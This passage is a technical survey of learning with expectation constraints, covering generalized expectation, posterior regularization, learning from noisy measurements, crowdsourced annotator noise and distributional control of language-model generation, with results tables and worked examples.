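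*Alternating Projections for Learning with Expectation Constraints* (Bellare, Druck and McCallum, 2012) avoids computing the covariance by reintroducing q. As Ganchev and colleagues point out, this method is the same as PR with penalized slack. It alternates between projecting the model to get q and refitting the model until the averages of its own features match those under q. Both steps need only averages, so the running time returns to n|Y|² as long as the constraints span no more of the sequence than the model's features do. The speedup therefore comes from replacing the GE penalty with the smaller PR penalty.

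In ten comparisons on document classification, Bellare and colleagues found that alternating projections did significantly better than GE in three and significantly worse in two. With 200 unlabelled housing ads and no labelled ones, GE had reached 66.6% accuracy, while alternating projections reached 61.2% with the same constraints. Adding the constraint that 90% of adjacent words share a label raised the accuracy of alternating projections to 68.1%. GE would have needed the n|Y|⁴ computation to use that constraint.

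The computational argument against GE has since weakened. Wang and Manning report that Gregory Druck showed in 2011 how to compute the exact GE gradient for a CRF with no more computation than ordinary training. One useful step is to multiply each constraint feature by its gap and add up the results before taking any covariance, which leaves a single score to compare with the model features, however many constraints there are. Wang and Manning also judge GE to be the more accurate method in practice.

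### Label proportions and the degenerate solution

The simplest knowledge to supply is the share of each label in the data. Mann and McCallum call this special case label regularization. In 2010 they tested it on predicting the local structure of proteins, with 83,000 unlabelled examples and the true proportions as targets. With 2 labelled examples, it raised the accuracy of a log-linear classifier from 52.4% to 57.1%. With 100, accuracy rose from 56.7% to 58.5%, and with 1,000 it did not improve.

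A model can satisfy such a target without learning to tell the classes apart. Suppose 80% of 1,000 documents are about hockey and 20% about baseball. A good classifier gives hockey a probability near 1 in 800 documents and near 0 in the other 200. A useless one gives 0.8 in every document and labels them all hockey. Both average 0.8, so the penalty and its gradient are zero for both. With no labelled documents, the Gaussian prior favours the useless model, because a single constant weight of ln 4 (about 1.4) produces 0.8 for every document, whereas separating the documents takes many weights or large ones.

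Mann and McCallum considered counting the winning labels instead of averaging probabilities, but the count changes in jumps and has no usable gradient. So they sharpened the predictions by raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling. At T = 0.1, odds of 4 to 1 become about a million to 1. The average is then almost 1, and its KL penalty against the 80/20 target is about 2.3 nats.

This moves the degenerate solution but doesn't remove it. A model that gives hockey a probability of 0.535 in every document has odds of 1.15 to 1, which sharpen to 4 to 1 and match the target. They also used T = 0.1 only for problems with more than two labels. For two labels they set T = 1, which leaves the 80/20 case unchanged. They report that these settings worked well, but their tests always included some labelled examples, which train the model to tell the classes apart.

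Another remedy is to add a term that rewards confident predictions, which discourages the model from predicting a probability of 0.8 everywhere. This raised accuracy on the protein task from 65.4% to 66.3% with 1,000 labelled examples. It also helped on one text-classification task, but not in many of the other experiments.

### When the proportions are wrong

In the earlier test with wrong proportions, Mann and McCallum continued past 61% until all nine labels had about 11% each. By then accuracy had dropped further and levelled off. The method's tolerance for smaller errors may come partly from how accuracy is scored, since only the winning label counts. A model can move toward a false proportion by becoming less certain while most of its answers stay the same.

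The 2010 paper adds a more realistic test, taking the proportions from the same few labelled sequences that train the model. The table shows the percentage of words that a CRF labelled correctly in housing ads and bibliographic citations.

| Labelled sequences | Ads: no proportions | Ads: estimated | Ads: true | Citations: no proportions | Citations: estimated | Citations: true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
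| 1 | 41.2 | 41.3 | 45.7 | 24.9 | 25.5 | 37.3 |
| 5 | 48.4 | 51.9 | 56.2 | 52.4 | 52.4 | 54.7 |
| 10 | 55.9 | 57.5 | 63.0 | 56.1 | 55.5 | 57.9 |
| 50 | 71.7 | 73.7 | 74.0 | 67.8 | 67.5 | 68.0 |
| 100 | 75.8 | 77.4 | 77.1 | 72.7 | 72.4 | 72.0 |

With one labelled citation, the true proportions raised accuracy by 12 points and the estimated ones by less than 1. With ten or more, the estimates did slightly worse than using no proportions, though the difference was no larger than the usual variation between runs. With 100, even the true proportions lowered accuracy a little. So GE can tolerate a poor target, but much of its benefit with few labels depends on a good one.

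The error in these estimates is random and shrinks as the sample grows. In a separate test on finding names in news text, proportions from 1,000 sampled words did as well as those from larger samples. None of these experiments covers an annotator who consistently favours the wrong label, for example by calling a rare label the most common one.

### Labelled features

A person can also say which class a single word suggests. In 2008, Druck, Mann and McCallum trained document classifiers on statements such as "*puck* suggests hockey", with no labelled documents (*Learning from Labeled Features using Generalized Expectation Criteria*). Each statement sets a target for the model's average prediction over the documents that contain the word. This rules out the simplest degenerate solution, in which the model makes the same prediction for every document, because that prediction cannot be 90% hockey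 for documents with "puck" and 90% baseball for documents with "braves". The model could still meet the "puck" target by giving every document with that word the same 0.9 probability of hockey.

A program that groups words by topic proposed the candidates, and the annotator assigned each one a class or discarded it. In the main experiments, every accepted word received a target of 90% for its class, so all the targets were guesses. The first tests simulated the annotator with a program that knew the true labels and accepted only strongly predictive words. Scores are F1 averaged over classes.

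| Task | Words labelled (average) | Labelled words vote | GE, only labelled words get weights | GE, all words get weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseball or hockey | 11 | 77.9 | 85.3 | 91.5 |
| Medicine or space | 14 | 85.7 | 86.7 | 92.7 |
| 20 newsgroups | 270 | 49.3 | 58.5 | 66.7 |
| Positive or negative film review | 5 | 61.6 | 60.7 | 62.3 |
| Finance or healthcare | 9 | 55.2 | 59.5 | 58.8 |

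The last two columns differ only in whether the covariance can pass weight to unlabelled words. Allowing this added 6 to 8 points in the top three tasks and almost nothing in the other two.

Druck and colleagues then timed three people as they labelled 100 words and 100 documents for each of three tasks. Labelling the words took less than a third of the time, and classifiers trained on them were on average 1 point more accurate than classifiers trained on the documents with another semi-supervised method. On the task of telling IBM discussions from Mac ones, a minute of labelling words gave 80% accuracy, while ten minutes of labelling documents gave 77%.

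The people were less strict than the simulated annotator, which would have accepted only 62% of the words they labelled. Most of the words it would have rejected were moderately relevant, so a target of 90% was probably too high for many of them. *Reducing Annotation Effort using Generalized Expectation Criteria* (Druck, Mann and McCallum, 2007), an earlier report on the experiment, states that 92% of the labelled words were given the correct class. It leaves out the results of several other participants, who knew too little about the subjects to finish and were the most likely to choose the wrong class. The study therefore supports guessing the strength of an association only when the annotator knows the subject.

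Guessed targets also worked for written rules. Bellare and colleagues assumed that most of the citation rules of Chang and colleagues hold 99% of the time. Using alternating projections, they raised accuracy from 62.2% to 74.6% with 5 labelled citations, and from 94.0% to 94.8% with 300.

Wang and Manning used another model as the annotator. An English model for recognizing names gave each word a probability for every label, and they used these probabilities as targets for the matching words in Chinese and German translations. With no labelled sentences in either language, the new models reached F1 scores of 64% in Chinese and 60% in German. Ordinary training needed 12,000 labelled Chinese sentences or 1,500 German ones to do as well. Using probabilities instead of labels preserves the English model's uncertainty, so a word with a 60% probability of being a person's name gets a target of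 0.6. But if the English model gives a wrong label a high probability, the target repeats the error.

### Two annotators who report the same fact

Liang and colleagues object that GE does not handle redundant information coherently. They argue that when the constraint features are the same as the model features, matching the averages should amount to ordinary supervised learning, but under GE it does not. Ordinary training adjusts each weight according to the gap in that weight's own feature. In GE, every constraint adjusts every weight whose feature it covaries with, so two overlapping constraints adjust the same weights twice. McCallum and colleagues show that GE does include maximum likelihood if the score compares whole distributions over outputs. The problem comes from adding separate penalties for overlapping features.

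Suppose two annotators say that 80% of answers should carry a warning and a third says 50%. With equal squared penalties and nothing else in the objective, the model settles at the mean of the three reports, 70%. If the second annotator copied the first, there are only two independent reports and the answer should be 65%. With ten 80% reports and one 50% report, the rate rises to 77%. The copies change the rate only because the 50% report opposes them. If every report is 80% and no other term in the objective moves the rate away from that, the model stops at 80% however many reports there are.

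The published evidence on this point is indirect. Liang and colleagues compared their method with earlier GE results on housing ads. With 10 labelled ads, GE scored 74.6% and their method scored 71.4%. With 100, GE scored 80.5% and their method scored 82.5%. They took their method's larger gain from the added labels as a sign that it combines labels and constraints better. They may be right, but the two systems also used different word features, and the experiment did not deliberately duplicate a constraint.

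PR is open to the same objection when the developer penalizes the sum of the misses. Strict PR ignores an exact copy, since repeating a constraint leaves the allowed set unchanged, but it has no solution here because no distribution can have a rate of exactly 80% and exactly 50% at once. Penalizing only the largest miss would give 65% in the GE example, however many copies there were. It would also give 65% if ten annotators had arrived at 80% independently and only one had given 50%, even though the ten would then deserve more weight. The right answer depends on whether the annotators' errors are related, and in GE the developer can account for that only by adjusting the penalties by hand.

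## Learning from measurements: constraints as noisy evidence

Posterior regularization and generalized expectation criteria both begin with a target and a decision about how hard to pull toward it. Liang and colleagues begin with an account of how the annotator's figure came about. The inputs X₁ … Xₙ have correct outputs Y₁ … Yₙ that nobody has seen. The annotator reports the total of a constraint feature over those outputs, with some error:

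b = φ(X₁, Y₁) + … + φ(Xₙ, Yₙ) + W

b is the reported value and W is the noise. Suppose there are 1,000 answers about medicines, and φ is 1 for an answer that should carry a dosage warning. The panel's reported 80% then becomes b = 800, and W is the panel's error. Training infers the outputs and parameters that would have made the report likely. The penalty weight, which a GE user has to guess, becomes a claim about the panel's accuracy that someone could check.

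### Labels, rates and preferences in one form

Most kinds of supervision fit this equation once φ is chosen suitably. The examples below use housing ads.

| What the annotator supplies | What φ adds up | Reported value |
|---|---|---|
| The full labelling of ad 17 | 1 if the input is ad 17 and the output is that labelling | 1 |
| The label of one word in ad 17 | 1 if the input is ad 17 and that word has the label | 1 |
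| "*Bedroom* means size 90% of the time" | Occurrences of *bedroom* labelled "size" | 0.9 × all occurrences of *bedroom* |
| "30% of words describe features" | Words labelled "features" | 0.3 × all words |
| "'Features' is more common than 'rent'" | Words labelled "features" minus words labelled "rent" | 0, with one-sided noise |

In the last row, the developer sets b to 0 and lets the noise take any value from −n to 0, where n is the number of words. The difference between the two counts must then lie between 0 and n, which is all that the annotator claimed. An annotator who knows which label is most common, but would have to make up a percentage, can therefore give just the ordering. Liang and colleagues use the same method to require that each field of an ad form a single block. They let the number of times a block of that field begins lie between 0 and 1.

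Constraint features and model features serve different purposes here, even when they look identical. For example, a feature might pick out words ending in "-room" with the label "size". As a constraint feature, it is paired with a report of how often such words have that label, whereas as a model feature it only expresses the assumption that such words should be labelled alike. Liang and colleagues advise making constraint features narrow, because narrow facts are easier to measure, and model features broad, because broad features generalize, so that a report about *bedroom* can affect how the model labels *bathroom*.

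### What the noise distribution decides

The full model multiplies three probabilities:

p(θ, Y, b | X) = p(θ) · p_θ(Y | X) · p_N(b | φ(X, Y))

The three factors are a prior over the parameters, the model's probability for the hidden outputs, and the probability that the annotator would report b if those outputs were correct. In the last factor, φ(X, Y) is the total over all the data. Summing their product over every possible Y and rescaling gives the posterior distribution over θ given the reports.

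One can think of pseudo-measurements, which a person sets by hand, as sharpening a vague prior before the real measurements update it. Statisticians do something similar when they add a few imaginary heads and tails to a coin's record before tossing it.

With box noise, every error up to some size ε is equally likely and anything larger is impossible. With Gaussian noise, large errors are unlikely but never ruled out, and the logarithm of p_N is, apart from a constant,

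−(b − φ(X, Y))² / 2s²

where s is the standard deviation of the annotator's error. Suppose the panel's figures typically miss by 10 percentage points. Measured as a rate, s is 0.1, and the squared gap gets a weight of 1/(2 × 0.1²) = 50. A gap of 40 points then costs 8 nats. If the panel typically misses by 20 points, the same gap costs 2.

The noise level also determines how quickly the panel should lose influence as better evidence arrives. Suppose an expert checks 20 answers individually and finds that 10 need a warning. A sample of 20 has an error of about 11 points, so it counts for slightly less than a panel with an error of 10 points, and the combined estimate is about 67%. If the expert checks 200 answers and finds 100 that need a warning, the estimate drops to 53%. But if the developer had assumed a panel error of 3 points, the estimate after 200 checked answers would still be 67%.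 A GE penalty behaves the same way if the developer sets its weight from s and doesn't rescale it as labels are added. The measurement view adds a reason for choosing one weight over another.

The framework also offers a way to handle the earlier problem of copied reports, where two annotators report 80% and one reports 50%. Under box noise of 10 points, the reports contradict each other, since no rate lies both between 70% and 90% and between 40% and 60%. Independent Gaussian noise gives 70%, as GE did. If the developer knows that the second annotator copied the first, they can give those two reports a single shared error, which lowers the estimate to 65%. But the framework can't detect copying from two identical reports, and the noise that Liang and colleagues propose is independent across measurements, so it doesn't account for copying.

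### Why nobody computes the exact answer

Taking the most probable θ, the exact problem is to maximize

L(θ) + ln E_p[ p_N(b | φ(X, Y)) ]

where L(θ) again covers labelled data and the prior, and the average runs over every joint labelling of the unlabelled data. A reported total ties those labels together. If a stretch of text contains exactly two nouns and the first two words are nouns, no later word can be one, even if the model tags each word separately.

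Raghunathan, Frostig and colleagues (2016) write in *Estimation from Indirect Supervision with Linear Moments* that the supervision makes the calculation intractable, even though the model itself may be simple. They add that the usual workarounds, including the one Liang and colleagues adopted, don't guarantee how good the approximation will be.

Their own solution pools many reports instead of inferring the labels in each one. An annotator sees part of a sentence, such as "fox jumps over the lazy dog", and reports that it contains two nouns. One such count provides little information about any word. With thousands of them, least-squares regression can estimate how likely each word in the vocabulary is to be a noun, by finding the probabilities that best reproduce the counts. This needs no approximation to the posterior, but it assumes that a word's tag depends only on the word itself, so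 "run" would be equally likely to be a verb in every context.

The same paper treats a case in which the annotator's error is known exactly because it was designed in. In randomized response, a survey technique for sensitive questions, each person tells the truth with some fixed probability and otherwise gives a random answer. Suppose people tell the truth half the time and otherwise flip a coin. If the true rate of "yes" is 80%, then 65% of the answers will be "yes" on average, and anyone who knows the procedure can recover the 80%: (0.65 − 0.25)/0.5 = 0.8. The corrected average is right even though no single answer can be trusted. However, the added randomness makes the estimate vary more, so the survey needs more people to reach the same precision. When truthful answers are rare, halving their share roughly quadruples the number needed. We don't know exactly how human annotators err, so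 correcting their answers requires an estimate or an assumption.

### How the other methods follow by approximation

Ganchev and colleagues showed that three simplifications turn the exact objective into those of the earlier methods. The simplifications change only the term for the report and leave L(θ) as it is.

The exact term averages the noise probability over all labellings. Suppose we average the feature instead, and apply the noise to the result:

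ln E_p[ p_N(b | φ) ] becomes ln p_N(b | E_p[φ])

This is GE. With Gaussian noise it is the squared penalty, with a weight of 1/2s².

To avoid the covariance in the GE gradient, let a separate distribution q stand in for the model inside the noise term, and charge for the difference between them:

max over q of { ln p_N(b | E_q[φ]) − KL(q ‖ p) }

This objective is posterior regularization (PR). With box noise, its first term is constant when the average under q is within ε of b and minus infinity otherwise, so the average can differ from b by at most ε. Gaussian noise allows a difference of any size, with a penalty proportional to its square.

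Finally, allow q to hold only one labelling y. Its average is then simply φ(y), and the KL divergence is −ln p(y), which leaves

max over y of { ln p_N(b | φ(y)) + ln p(y) }

This is constraint-driven learning, the method that Chang and colleagues introduced.

Suppose a model writes leaflets that cover ten medicines, and each leaflet contains either all ten dosage warnings or none, with equal probability, so the average is five. An annotator who has seen the correct version of one leaflet reports "five warnings, give or take one". Under the exact objective, the report counts decisively against the model, which has zero probability of producing a leaflet with four to six warnings. GE and PR compare only the model's average with the report, so under them the model fits perfectly.

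The table gives the penalty in nats for this model and for one that includes each of the ten warnings independently with probability one half. It omits a constant that all the methods share. For the all-or-none model, "all ten" and "none" each count as one output.

| Model | Reported count | Exact | GE | PR | Single labelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All or none | 5 ± 1 | infinite | 0 | 0 | infinite |
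| Independent | 5 ± 1 | 0.42 | 0 | 0 | 6.93 |
| All or none | 10 ± 1 | 0.69 | infinite | 0.37 | 0.69 |
| Independent | 10 ± 1 | 4.53 | infinite | 3.68 | 6.93 |

A report of "ten, give or take one" reverses the first result. The all-or-none model produces ten warnings half the time, so the exact penalty is only ln 2, or 0.69. GE compares the report with the average of five and rejects the model completely. GE can therefore be too lenient or too strict, while PR can only be too lenient, at least for noise like the box and the Gaussian, whose log-probability curves downward as the error grows. The single labelling is never more lenient than the exact objective, because it keeps only one term of a sum. The loss is serious for the independent model, because the method counts only one of the 672 ways to include four, five or six warnings out of ten.

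How much this matters depends on the data. If a model answers 1,000 separate questions and has an independent 50% chance of including a warning in each answer, the actual number of warnings will usually be within about 16 of 500. This spread of 1.6 percentage points is negligible compared with a panel's error of 10 points. The approximation fails when the parts being counted are correlated, as they can be within one long output. It is exact when the model is certain of a single labelling.

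Ganchev and colleagues also consider the GE version reasonable in its own right, since a reported value might describe an average over possible labellings instead of one actual labelling. That interpretation suits the dosage panel, which asks for a rate, but not a census, which counts actual people.

### The calculation that Liang and colleagues ran

Liang and colleagues make two approximations. They keep a single best value of θ instead of a distribution over parameters, and they require the measurements to hold only on average under q. The result is the PR objective, which they solve as a saddle-point problem, meaning that they minimize over one set of numbers while maximizing over another:

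min over θ, max over λ of { −b·λ − ln Z_θ(λ) − ε|λ| + R(θ) }

R(θ) is the prior's penalty on the parameters. For a fixed θ, the remaining terms are the dual of the projection in PR, except that λ can now be negative because box noise bounds the total above and below. With Gaussian noise, s²λ²/2 would replace ε|λ|.

The program alternates between small steps in λ and θ. Each step uses a random subset of the data and requires only ordinary averages. A step in λ moves the average of the constraint feature under q toward the reported value. A step in θ moves the model's averages of its own features toward their averages under q. The program returns the mean of the parameter values it passed through, which is steadier than the final value.

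Chang and colleagues set their penalties by hand. In learning from measurements, the developer still has to specify the noise, but the multipliers follow from it. Liang and colleagues consider this more natural, and it probably is, since "accurate to within 10 points" is easier for a person to interpret than "λ = 1.25".

### Housing ads with labels and word frequencies

The main experiment used 1,000 Craigslist ads and a conditional random field with 11 possible labels per word. Some ads were fully labelled. The other measurements gave the frequency of the most common label for each of 33 words, three for each label. The table shows the percentage of words labelled correctly in 100 test ads, alongside the published results of the two rival methods.

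| Method | 10 labelled ads | 25 labelled ads | 100 labelled ads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurements, labelled ads only | 67.7 | 75.6 | 81.5 |
| Measurements, labelled ads and 33 words | 71.4 | 76.5 | 82.5 |
| Constraint-driven learning | 74.7 | 78.5 | 81.7 |
| GE | 74.6 | 77.2 | 80.5 |

The word frequencies helped most when labels were scarce, adding 3.7 points with 10 ads and about 1 point with 25 or 100. The measurement method beat both competing methods with 100 ads but did worse than both with 10 and 25.

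The top row of the table casts doubt on Liang and colleagues' explanation that their method gains more from added labels because it combines labels and constraints better. Without word frequencies to combine with the labels, the same model gains 13.8 points between 10 and 100 ads, compared with 11.1 points when it uses them, and with 100 ads it already beats GE. Much of the final lead may come from the underlying model, whose features included 100 clusters of similar words. A method that starts lower also has more room to improve. The competing methods also used different knowledge. Chang and colleagues' rules for these ads included structural ones, such as a minimum field length of three words.

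According to a footnote, Liang and colleagues measured the word frequencies on the 100 available labelled ads, extrapolated them to the rest, and assumed zero noise. The column headed "10 labelled ads" therefore draws on the labels of 100 ads, at least for those 33 words. Frequencies from a sample do contain error (for a word that occurs 20 times, a true share of 90% would typically come out 7 points too high or too low), but the method treated them as exact. So the experiment tests whether accurate rates are useful alongside labels, but it doesn't test the noise term, which is the part of the framework meant for fallible annotators.

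### Choosing what to ask next

Because labels and rates have the same form, a developer can ask which of them to collect next. Liang and colleagues score a possible measurement by its expected gain minus its cost:

U(φ) = E[ R(φ, b) ] − C(φ)

C is the cost of asking. R is the model's expected accuracy after learning the answer b, judged by its own predictions, and it is averaged over the answers possible under the current model. For each candidate question, the program draws a few possible answers, briefly retrains the model on each one, and computes the retrained model's expected accuracy on a separate set of unlabelled inputs. It then asks the question with the highest score and repeats the process.

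The program looks only one question ahead, so it can miss a pair of questions that are valuable together. Also, because the true labels are unknown, R is the model's own estimate of its accuracy, which will be too high if the model is overconfident.

On artificial data with four classes, where every question cost the same, this procedure clearly beat asking at random, whether the questions concerned single examples or groups of them. It was only slightly better than asking wherever the model is most uncertain, which takes much less computation. That simpler rule ignores how many other predictions an answer would change, which can differ between questions the model is equally uncertain about.

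The full procedure was too slow for real text, so Liang and colleagues used the uncertainty rule to train a part-of-speech tagger on newspaper sentences. The rule beat random choice both for selecting sentences to label and for selecting words to annotate with their most common tag. Selecting the most frequent words did worse than choosing words at random, presumably because the frequent words were too similar.

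Druck, Settles and McCallum, in *Active Learning by Labeling Features*, doubted that the full procedure would ever be practical, and noted that nobody had tried it with real people. They built a GE version in which the program shows a word, and the annotator either says which labels the word suggests or skips it. The option to skip matters for reliability, because an annotator who has to answer will sometimes guess. In their timings, people took about 4 seconds to label a word, 2 seconds to skip one, and 0.7 seconds to label a single word within an ad.

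Using those timings and a simulated annotator, they compared ten minutes of labelling words with ten minutes of labelling whole examples. They chose words by multiplying the model's average uncertainty where a word occurs by the logarithm of how often it occurs. Labelling these words gave 74.6% accuracy on housing ads and 88.1% on citations, while the best results from labelling whole examples were 57.9% and 83.2%. Choosing words by frequency alone again gave mixed results. It was better than random choice on the ads (71.6% against 64.8%) but worse on the citations (79.8% against 83.7%).

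Three real annotators then tried both kinds of work, and all three got better models from labelling words. The one who worked on the ads complained that the label definitions were imprecise, which is a source of error regardless of which questions annotators are asked.

### Giving each annotator a noise level

In *Learning from Measurements in Crowdsourcing Models*, Felt, Ringger and colleagues (2018) observed that earlier applications of learning from measurements had assumed one trusted annotator and ignored the noise term. They gave each annotator j a separate noise variance v_j and estimated it along with the labels. They modelled each report as the true total plus Gaussian noise with that variance, after rescaling every kind of report to run from 0 to 1. Without the rescaling, an error of 50 in a count of 1,000 documents would count as a far larger error than a wrong label on one document.

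The estimate of an annotator's variance has a simple form:

v_j = (β + ½ × sum of squared gaps) / (α + K/2 − 1)

K is the number of reports from that annotator, and each gap is the difference between a report and the total that the current labels imply. Because those labels are uncertain, the program uses the expected squared gap. α and β set how much to trust someone who hasn't reported anything yet. The program estimates the labels, giving more weight to annotators with low variance, then re-estimates the variances and repeats both steps.

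Felt and colleagues illustrate this with a tweet wishing that good weather would return. Alice labels it positive, and the model puts the probability of "positive" at 75%. Bob labels it negative, which lowers both the probability, to 50%, and the model's estimate of each annotator's reliability. Carol doesn't label the tweet, but reports that the word "good" is positive. The probability rises to 80%, and Alice's estimated reliability recovers some of its loss while Bob's falls further. Then Dave, whom the developer trusted from the start, reports that "wishing" is a negative word. The probability falls to 20%, and now Bob looks reliable while Alice and Carol don't.

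In a simulation, five annotators with accuracies from 50% to 70% labelled 20,000 newsgroup posts until each post had about six labels. The method did about as well as standard ways of combining such labels. Adding 5,000 noisy reports about words improved its results, and a further 5,000 helped less. The simulated word reports had exactly the kind of noise the method assumes, so the improvement mostly confirms that the program works.

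The test with real people used 1,000 tweets about the weather and 20,000 labels from twenty annotators. Felt and colleagues paid other workers to list words typical of each class, and got 2,482 words, of which 216 appeared nowhere in the tweets. Using the remaining words raised accuracy substantially over the tweet labels alone. The word lists cost about $9, compared with $200 for the tweet labels at the same rate per task.

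This is evidence that rough, general statements from untrained people can improve a model that doesn't assume they are true. The scoring limits this evidence, because the reference answers were the annotators' own majority labels, restricted to the 724 tweets where at least nine out of ten further reviewers agreed with the majority. A majority vote over all 20,000 labels is therefore almost guaranteed to match these answers, and a mistake shared by the annotators and the reviewers would count as correct.

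Felt and colleagues also adapted the selection procedure to choose the annotator, the item and the kind of question together. There were more than 22,000 possible questions, too many to score in every round, so each round they scored 25 random candidates and kept the best ten. This still did better than choosing questions at random.

The method assumes that each annotator's noise is centred on the true total, so it treats an annotator who always leans the same way like one whose errors scatter widely. It gives that person's labels less weight, which offers some protection but doesn't correct the lean. The measurement framework can do better if the developer replaces the single variance with a table of how often each annotator reports one label when another is true. Felt and colleagues show that this choice reproduces Dawid and Skene's 1979 method. The table can capture one person's habit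 of calling neutral tweets negative, as long as most of the other annotators don't share it.

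## Expectation constraints on language models

The projection in posterior regularization (PR) relies on a sum over all possible outputs, which is feasible to compute for taggers and parsers. A language model has no hidden labels to constrain, and each word it generates depends on all the words before it, so the sum doesn't split into manageable pieces. Researchers who apply expectation constraints to language models therefore constrain the answers themselves and estimate averages from samples.

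### A constraint treated as a reward

Hu, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Generative Models with Learnable Knowledge Constraints*, made both changes. They express a piece of knowledge as a score f(y), which is higher for outputs that agree with it, and add a weighted version of this term to the model's ordinary training loss:

KL(q ‖ p_θ) − α E_q[f]

The number α sets how hard the constraint pulls. Training still alternates between two steps. With the model fixed, the q that minimizes the term is

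q(y) = p_θ(y) exp(αf(y)) / Z

With q fixed, the program refits the model to samples from the model itself, giving each sample a weight proportional to exp(αf(y)).

Researchers in reinforcement learning had already derived the same formula from a different problem. In reinforcement learning, a policy gives the probability of each action in each situation, and a reward scores the result. A policy that is updated too quickly to increase the reward can become unstable, so several algorithms penalize KL divergence from the old policy. One of them, relative entropy policy search, minimizes exactly the term above with the reward in place of f. The table below shows how Hu and colleagues match the parts. Its last column is a method that infers a reward from examples of expert behaviour.

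| Posterior regularization | Reinforcement learning with a KL charge | Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Generated output | Situation and action | Expert's demonstration |
| Current model p | Old policy | Uniform distribution |
| Constraint score f | Reward | Reward to be inferred |
| Projection q | New policy | Policy the expert is assumed to follow |

The match is exact for this form of PR, but this form no longer includes a target. In the medicine example, let f be 1 for an answer with a dosage warning and 0 otherwise, and set α to 1.79. The first round multiplies the odds of a warning by 6, which raises its probability from 40% to 80%. If refitting brings the model to 80% and no other term in the loss opposes the change, the next round multiplies the odds by 6 again, giving 96%. Under a constraint of "at least 80%", the constraint's multiplier would have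 dropped to zero after the first round. For a yes-or-no feature, a reward of α is the same as a PR constraint with a target of 100% and a penalty of α for each unit of shortfall.

Hu and colleagues used the match to learn part of the constraint. One of their tasks was to redraw a photographed person in a new pose. The constraint required each body part in the generated image to match the same part in the true image, and a network trained on other photographs labelled the pixels as head, legs and so on. That network is an annotator with systematic errors, because the new photographs differ from its training photographs.

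The obvious way to improve such an annotator is to adjust it until the generated outputs score higher. But early in training those outputs are poor, so the annotator learns to approve of poor work. Hu and colleagues borrowed the update from inverse reinforcement learning instead. It changes the annotator's parameters in the direction

α ( average of ∇f over real examples − average of ∇f under q )

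which raises the scores of real examples and lowers those of generated ones. In a survey covering 200 test images, people ranked the result with the learned constraint best in 77% of cases, the result with the fixed constraint in 12%, and the unconstrained model's result in 3%.

They also trained a network to fill gaps in sentences from film reviews. They measured its perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing among, so lower is better. Perplexity fell from 30.3 to 28.7 with the learned constraint, but rose to 31.3 when the constraint learned from the model's own outputs in the obvious way. The corrections in the two tasks came from real images and real sentences. A developer who has only the panel's figure of 80% has no comparable data with which to correct it.

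Li and Rush (2020), in *Posterior Control of Blackbox Generation*, added hidden labels to a neural text generator. Their model describes a table of facts, such as a restaurant's name, food and rating, and labels each stretch of text with the table field it expresses. The exact posterior over these labels is intractable, so a second, simpler network approximates it, and the constraints apply to that approximation. One penalty is 1 minus the probability that a phrase copied from the "food" field has the label "food". They used a penalty rather than a strict rule because copying is only a rough guide to meaning.

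### The closest distribution with the required averages

Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020), in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, brought the target back. Their method, generation with distributional control, starts from a list of features φ₁, φ₂, … and a required average b₁, b₂, … for each. The target distribution q is the PR projection of the base model p, applied to whole texts and with equalities in place of upper bounds. It again has an exponential form:

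q(y) = P(y) / Z, where P(y) = p(y) exp(λ₁φ₁(y) + λ₂φ₂(y) + …)

The multipliers have a plus sign here, so a positive λ makes a feature more common and a negative λ makes it rarer. If a yes-or-no feature must average 1, every text must have it. The exact solution then gives zero probability to texts without the feature and rescales the probabilities of the rest. The exponential form approaches this solution as λ goes to infinity.

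To find λ without summing over all texts, the program draws a large batch from the base model and reweights it:

estimated average of φ = Σⱼ wⱼ φ(yⱼ) / Σⱼ wⱼ, where wⱼ = exp(λ · φ(yⱼ))

Importance sampling lets the program use one batch of samples for every value of λ, because changing λ changes only the weights. Suppose 400 of 1,000 sampled medicine answers contain a warning. At λ = ln 6, each of these 400 answers counts six times, so the estimated share with a warning is 2,400/3,000, or 80%. The program adjusts λ by gradient steps until the estimates are close enough to the required averages.

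The batch has to contain the behaviour in question. If a model gives a warning in one answer in 100,000, a batch of 20,000 will probably contain none, and in that case no value of λ can raise the estimate above zero.

The projection also satisfies a version of Pythagoras's theorem. For any distribution c that has the required averages,

KL(c ‖ p) = KL(c ‖ q) + KL(q ‖ p)

The proof starts from the difference KL(c ‖ p) − KL(c ‖ q), which equals the average of ln(q/p) under c, or λ · E_c[φ] − ln Z. This depends on c only through the required averages, so it is the same for every c with those averages. Setting c = q shows that the value is KL(q ‖ p).

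For example, suppose the 40% of answers with warnings are split equally between curt and detailed ones. The projection to 80% gives 40% curt, 40% detailed and 20% without a warning. Another distribution, with 60% curt, 20% detailed and 20% without a warning, also meets the requirement. Its divergence from the base model is 0.44 nats, which is the sum, up to rounding, of its divergence from the projection (0.10 nats) and the projection's divergence from the base model (0.33 nats).

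This identity is useful for judging an annotator. If the right distribution has the required averages, moving to the projection brings the model closer to that distribution by exactly KL(q ‖ p), whatever the distribution's other properties. This guarantee doesn't hold if the averages are wrong. Khalifa and colleagues don't deliberately allow slack in the constraints, but a developer could add it and cap or penalize it as in PR, because the solution has the same form.

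### Training a model to match the target

The formula for q compares two finished texts easily, since Z cancels from the ratio of their probabilities. It does not give the probability of the next word. For that, one would need to know how often each possible continuation ends up with the required feature. Khalifa and colleagues therefore train a second copy of the language model, π, to imitate q:

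1. Draw texts from a proposal distribution r, which at the start is the base model.
2. For each text, take a gradient step that raises ln π(y), scaled by the weight P(y)/r(y).
3. Estimate whether π is now closer to q than r is, in KL divergence. If it is, use π as the new proposal.

This resembles ordinary fine-tuning on the model's own texts, except that the texts are weighted. As the proposal approaches q, the weights become equal and the procedure turns into standard supervised training. Updating the proposal sped up training in tests with three words of different rarity, and the speedup was larger for rarer words.

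Khalifa and colleagues compared distributional control with reward maximization in 17 experiments on GPT-2 small, which has 117 million parameters. Each experiment required every text to contain a certain word, contain a word from a list, or have a quality recognized by a classifier. Plain reward maximization quickly brought the share of texts meeting the constraint to a high level, but produced text such as "performance performance performance". Adding a KL penalty prevented much but not all of this damage. In one test for positive tone, 4,418 of 10,000 samples were the same sentence, "Thank you for supporting the journalism that our community needs!" Distributional control kept the texts more varied, but some of them did not meet the constraint.

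### The biography experiment

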